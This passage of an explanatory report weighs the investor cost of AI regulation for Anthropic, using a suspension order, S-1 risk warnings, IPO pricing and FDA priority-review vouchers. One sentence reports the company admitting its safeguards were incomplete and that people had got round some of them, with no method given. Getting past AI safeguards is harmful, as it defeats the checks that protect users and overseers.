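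The order took Anthropic's two newest models off the market, which was much harsher than a 30-day wait for a model nobody was using yet. A law that delayed every future model might still cost more than 4%, because the traders may have expected a quick settlement, which is what happened.

The market was also tiny, with $8.6 million in outstanding contracts according to Malwa, so a few traders could have moved the price. The contract had traded above $1,800 after Fable 5 came out on June 9 and had already fallen about 6% from that peak before the order, so its ordinary swings were at least as large as its move after the news.

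Commentators took the order more seriously than these traders did. The cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". Forbes described the order as a new kind of regulatory risk for investors. The commentators could be right even though the price recovered, because a company can survive one suspension and still be more likely to face another.

### What Anthropic told investors

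A company must file a form called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's became public on October 26 and devoted more than 90 pages to risks. The length means little, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies new listings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Warnings tied to particular events or to Anthropic's own products are more useful to investors than warnings any technology company could have written.

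#### Specific warnings

The clearest warning to investors concerns suspension. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic described the June restrictions and its decision to disable both models for everyone, and warned that the government could do something similar again (Reuters, carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

The draft also discussed the president's February order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned of "material revenue losses" from these events. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the Pentagon's label in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

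Nolan also reports that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Model suspensions could have the same effect. A hospital that builds its software around Claude might want a lower price or a guarantee that it can switch to another model, even if officials never suspend a model again.

Other warnings concern Anthropic's own judgement about releases. CBS News reports a warning that new models could develop so quickly that Anthropic lacks time to evaluate and safeguard them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company telling investors that it might discover some abilities only after deployment, and then need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company admitted its safeguards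 were "incomplete" and that people had already got round some of them.

Investors have reason to expect delays and withdrawals even without a new law. A compulsory review would hurt them only by adding further delay. It might also save them money if outside testers found a problem before launch that would otherwise have led to a recall.

#### Routine warnings

Anthropic also warned that rapidly changing AI laws in many places create uncertainty about developing and selling its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning is true but would apply to nearly any AI company. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that companies, particularly government contractors, routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them.

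The filing's comments on foreign competition are only slightly more specific. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports a warning that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let rivals elsewhere innovate and grow faster. Anthropic also warned that new orders or laws about Chinese customers could limit where it deploys its models. Investors can't estimate the cost of a testing rule from either warning, and the main press accounts of the filing mention no such estimate.

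#### How much would a delay matter to shareholders?

Anthropic's prospectus shows third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a 30-day delay in its release would postpone roughly $565 million in revenue, nearly equal to the quarter's operating loss.

Much of that would come out of profit in the short run. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it would owe many of those payments even if a model launched late. But it could use some of the computing power to run existing models during the wait, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

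$565 million is about 0.03% of the value of a company worth $1.75 trillion, so a single delay could spoil a quarter's results yet barely affect the company's value. A large fall in the share price would make sense only if investors thought delays would recur, rivals would use them to take customers, or officials might block a model permanently.

### Anthropic's first day on the market

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, two weeks after the sell-off. It sold 980 million shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97, up 17% from the offer price, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows.

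By then, investors knew that Democrats would control Congress and could read Anthropic's warnings about suspension. They still paid more than the company had planned to charge, so most buyers evidently didn't think a testing rule would ruin it. But they may have paid less because of regulatory risk, and nobody knows what they would have paid without that risk.

Underwriters usually set the price of a new share below what the market will pay, so the 17% gain isn't good evidence that investors were relaxed about regulation. By Ritter's count, US companies that have gone public since 1980 gained about 19% on average on their first day of trading. Moran quotes one investor, Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors, who attributed the interest in Anthropic to a shift in attention from spending on computing to the results of that spending.

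Shareholders also have to judge how much Anthropic would slow down voluntarily. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Amodei's promise is reliable, a compulsory review would cost shareholders less, because Anthropic would often have waited anyway.

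Anthropic's listing should make future policy news easier to study, since few other listed companies depend so heavily on frontier models. Researchers who want 120 trading days to estimate how its shares normally move will have to wait until about mid-May 2027. A committee vote in February would come too early for a standard event study, though researchers could instead estimate the shares' normal movement from trading after the vote.

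### What drug companies pay for a faster review

Share prices can't be used to estimate the cost of waiting for an AI review, but drug companies have put a price on waiting for review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA gives some companies a priority review voucher when it approves their drugs for neglected tropical diseases or rare childhood diseases. The company can use the voucher to speed up the review of another drug, or sell it.

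The FDA aims to finish a priority review in six months instead of the usual ten, so a voucher saves about four months. The voucher doesn't lower the standard of evidence, and the FDA can still reject the drug.

In 2015, AbbVie paid $350 million for a voucher, a record at the time. Prices later settled at around $100 million, then rose again. Zevra Therapeutics sold a voucher for $150 million in early 2025, and Bavarian Nordic sold one for $160 million that June. A $160 million voucher that speeds up review by four months works out to about $40 million a month, or $1.3 million a day. Scarcity probably explains part of the increase, because Congress had let the largest voucher programme lapse in December 2024.

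This is good evidence that companies will pay a lot just to gain time, but $40 million shouldn't be taken as the cost of a 30-day AI review. A successful drug can earn money under patent for a decade, while an AI model may lead its rivals for only a few weeks, so a month is a far larger share of the model's best period. But an AI developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, whereas a drug company may have nothing else to sell for the same disease.

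A voucher also moves one company ahead of its competitors, whereas a testing rule might delay all the leading developers equally and leave their order unchanged. The FDA has an established process, so a voucher buyer knows roughly what it is speeding up. A new AI review could end with a demand for months of retraining, and that risk might worry investors more than the basic 30 days.

A voucher's price depends on how many are for sale and who wants one. The buyer presumably expects to gain more than it pays, and a company with a blockbuster drug might gain several times as much. The $160 million sale shows what one voucher cost in one market, and the average cost of a four-month delay could be much higher or lower.

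### Could a clear rule make AI companies more valuable?

Investors may prefer a known cost to an unpredictable one. This argument is strongest for a law that limits officials as well as companies. Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would both make it harder for the government to repeat the June order under another legal power.

Suppose investors see a 20% chance that officials will suspend a developer's best models without warning, which would cost the developer 10% of its value. The expected loss is 2%. A new law then requires a 30-day review that costs 1% of the developer's value but cuts the chance of a sudden suspension to 5%, for an expected loss of 0.5%. The total expected loss falls from 2% to 1.5%, so the developer's value rises slightly when the law passes, despite the cost of the review. If the review cost 2%, the developer would lose value.

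A clear rule could have a further benefit if investors demand a higher return for holding shares exposed to political decisions. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis measured policy uncertainty by counting newspaper articles about it. When uncertainty rose, companies that depended heavily on government had more volatile share prices and invested less. A developer deciding whether to build a $10 billion data centre might similarly wait until it knew what it would be allowed to release.

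Passing a law doesn't always reduce uncertainty. In the model Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi present in *Uncertainty about Government Policy and Stock Prices* (2012), share prices fall on average when a government announces a policy change, partly because investors have had time to learn how the old policy works and know much less about the new one. The American AI Security Act could have this effect because it would leave the Commerce Department to decide which models it covers.

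The rally on November 4 provides a little evidence that investors value predictability. Some analysts thought a divided government would make fewer sharp changes to the law. If that explains the rally, investors were welcoming a lower chance of new legislation, which is nearly the opposite of welcoming a clear new rule. Cheaper oil also helped, and most of the optimism lasted only a day.

#### Who else might gain?

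Evaluators would most obviously benefit from a law, because it would oblige developers to buy or accept their services. Stock market investors would have trouble profiting from this, because METR and Transluce are nonprofits, while Irregular and Vals AI raise money privately. Accenture is listed, but its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so $100 million in new AI audits would increase it by only about 0.14%. Private funding rounds might show the effect of a rule more clearly, although evaluators are already raising money because of voluntary demand.

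Insurers could gain from a rule that gave them comparable test results for different models. They now have little basis for deciding whether to charge one developer twice as much as another. Standard tests and incident reports would help them set premiums for moderate losses, such as damage a model does to a customer's files.

Catastrophes are harder to insure. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one. Tests can't create that capacity. Since even a clean result can't rule out a dangerous ability, an insurer would probably cap its payout or exclude catastrophes.
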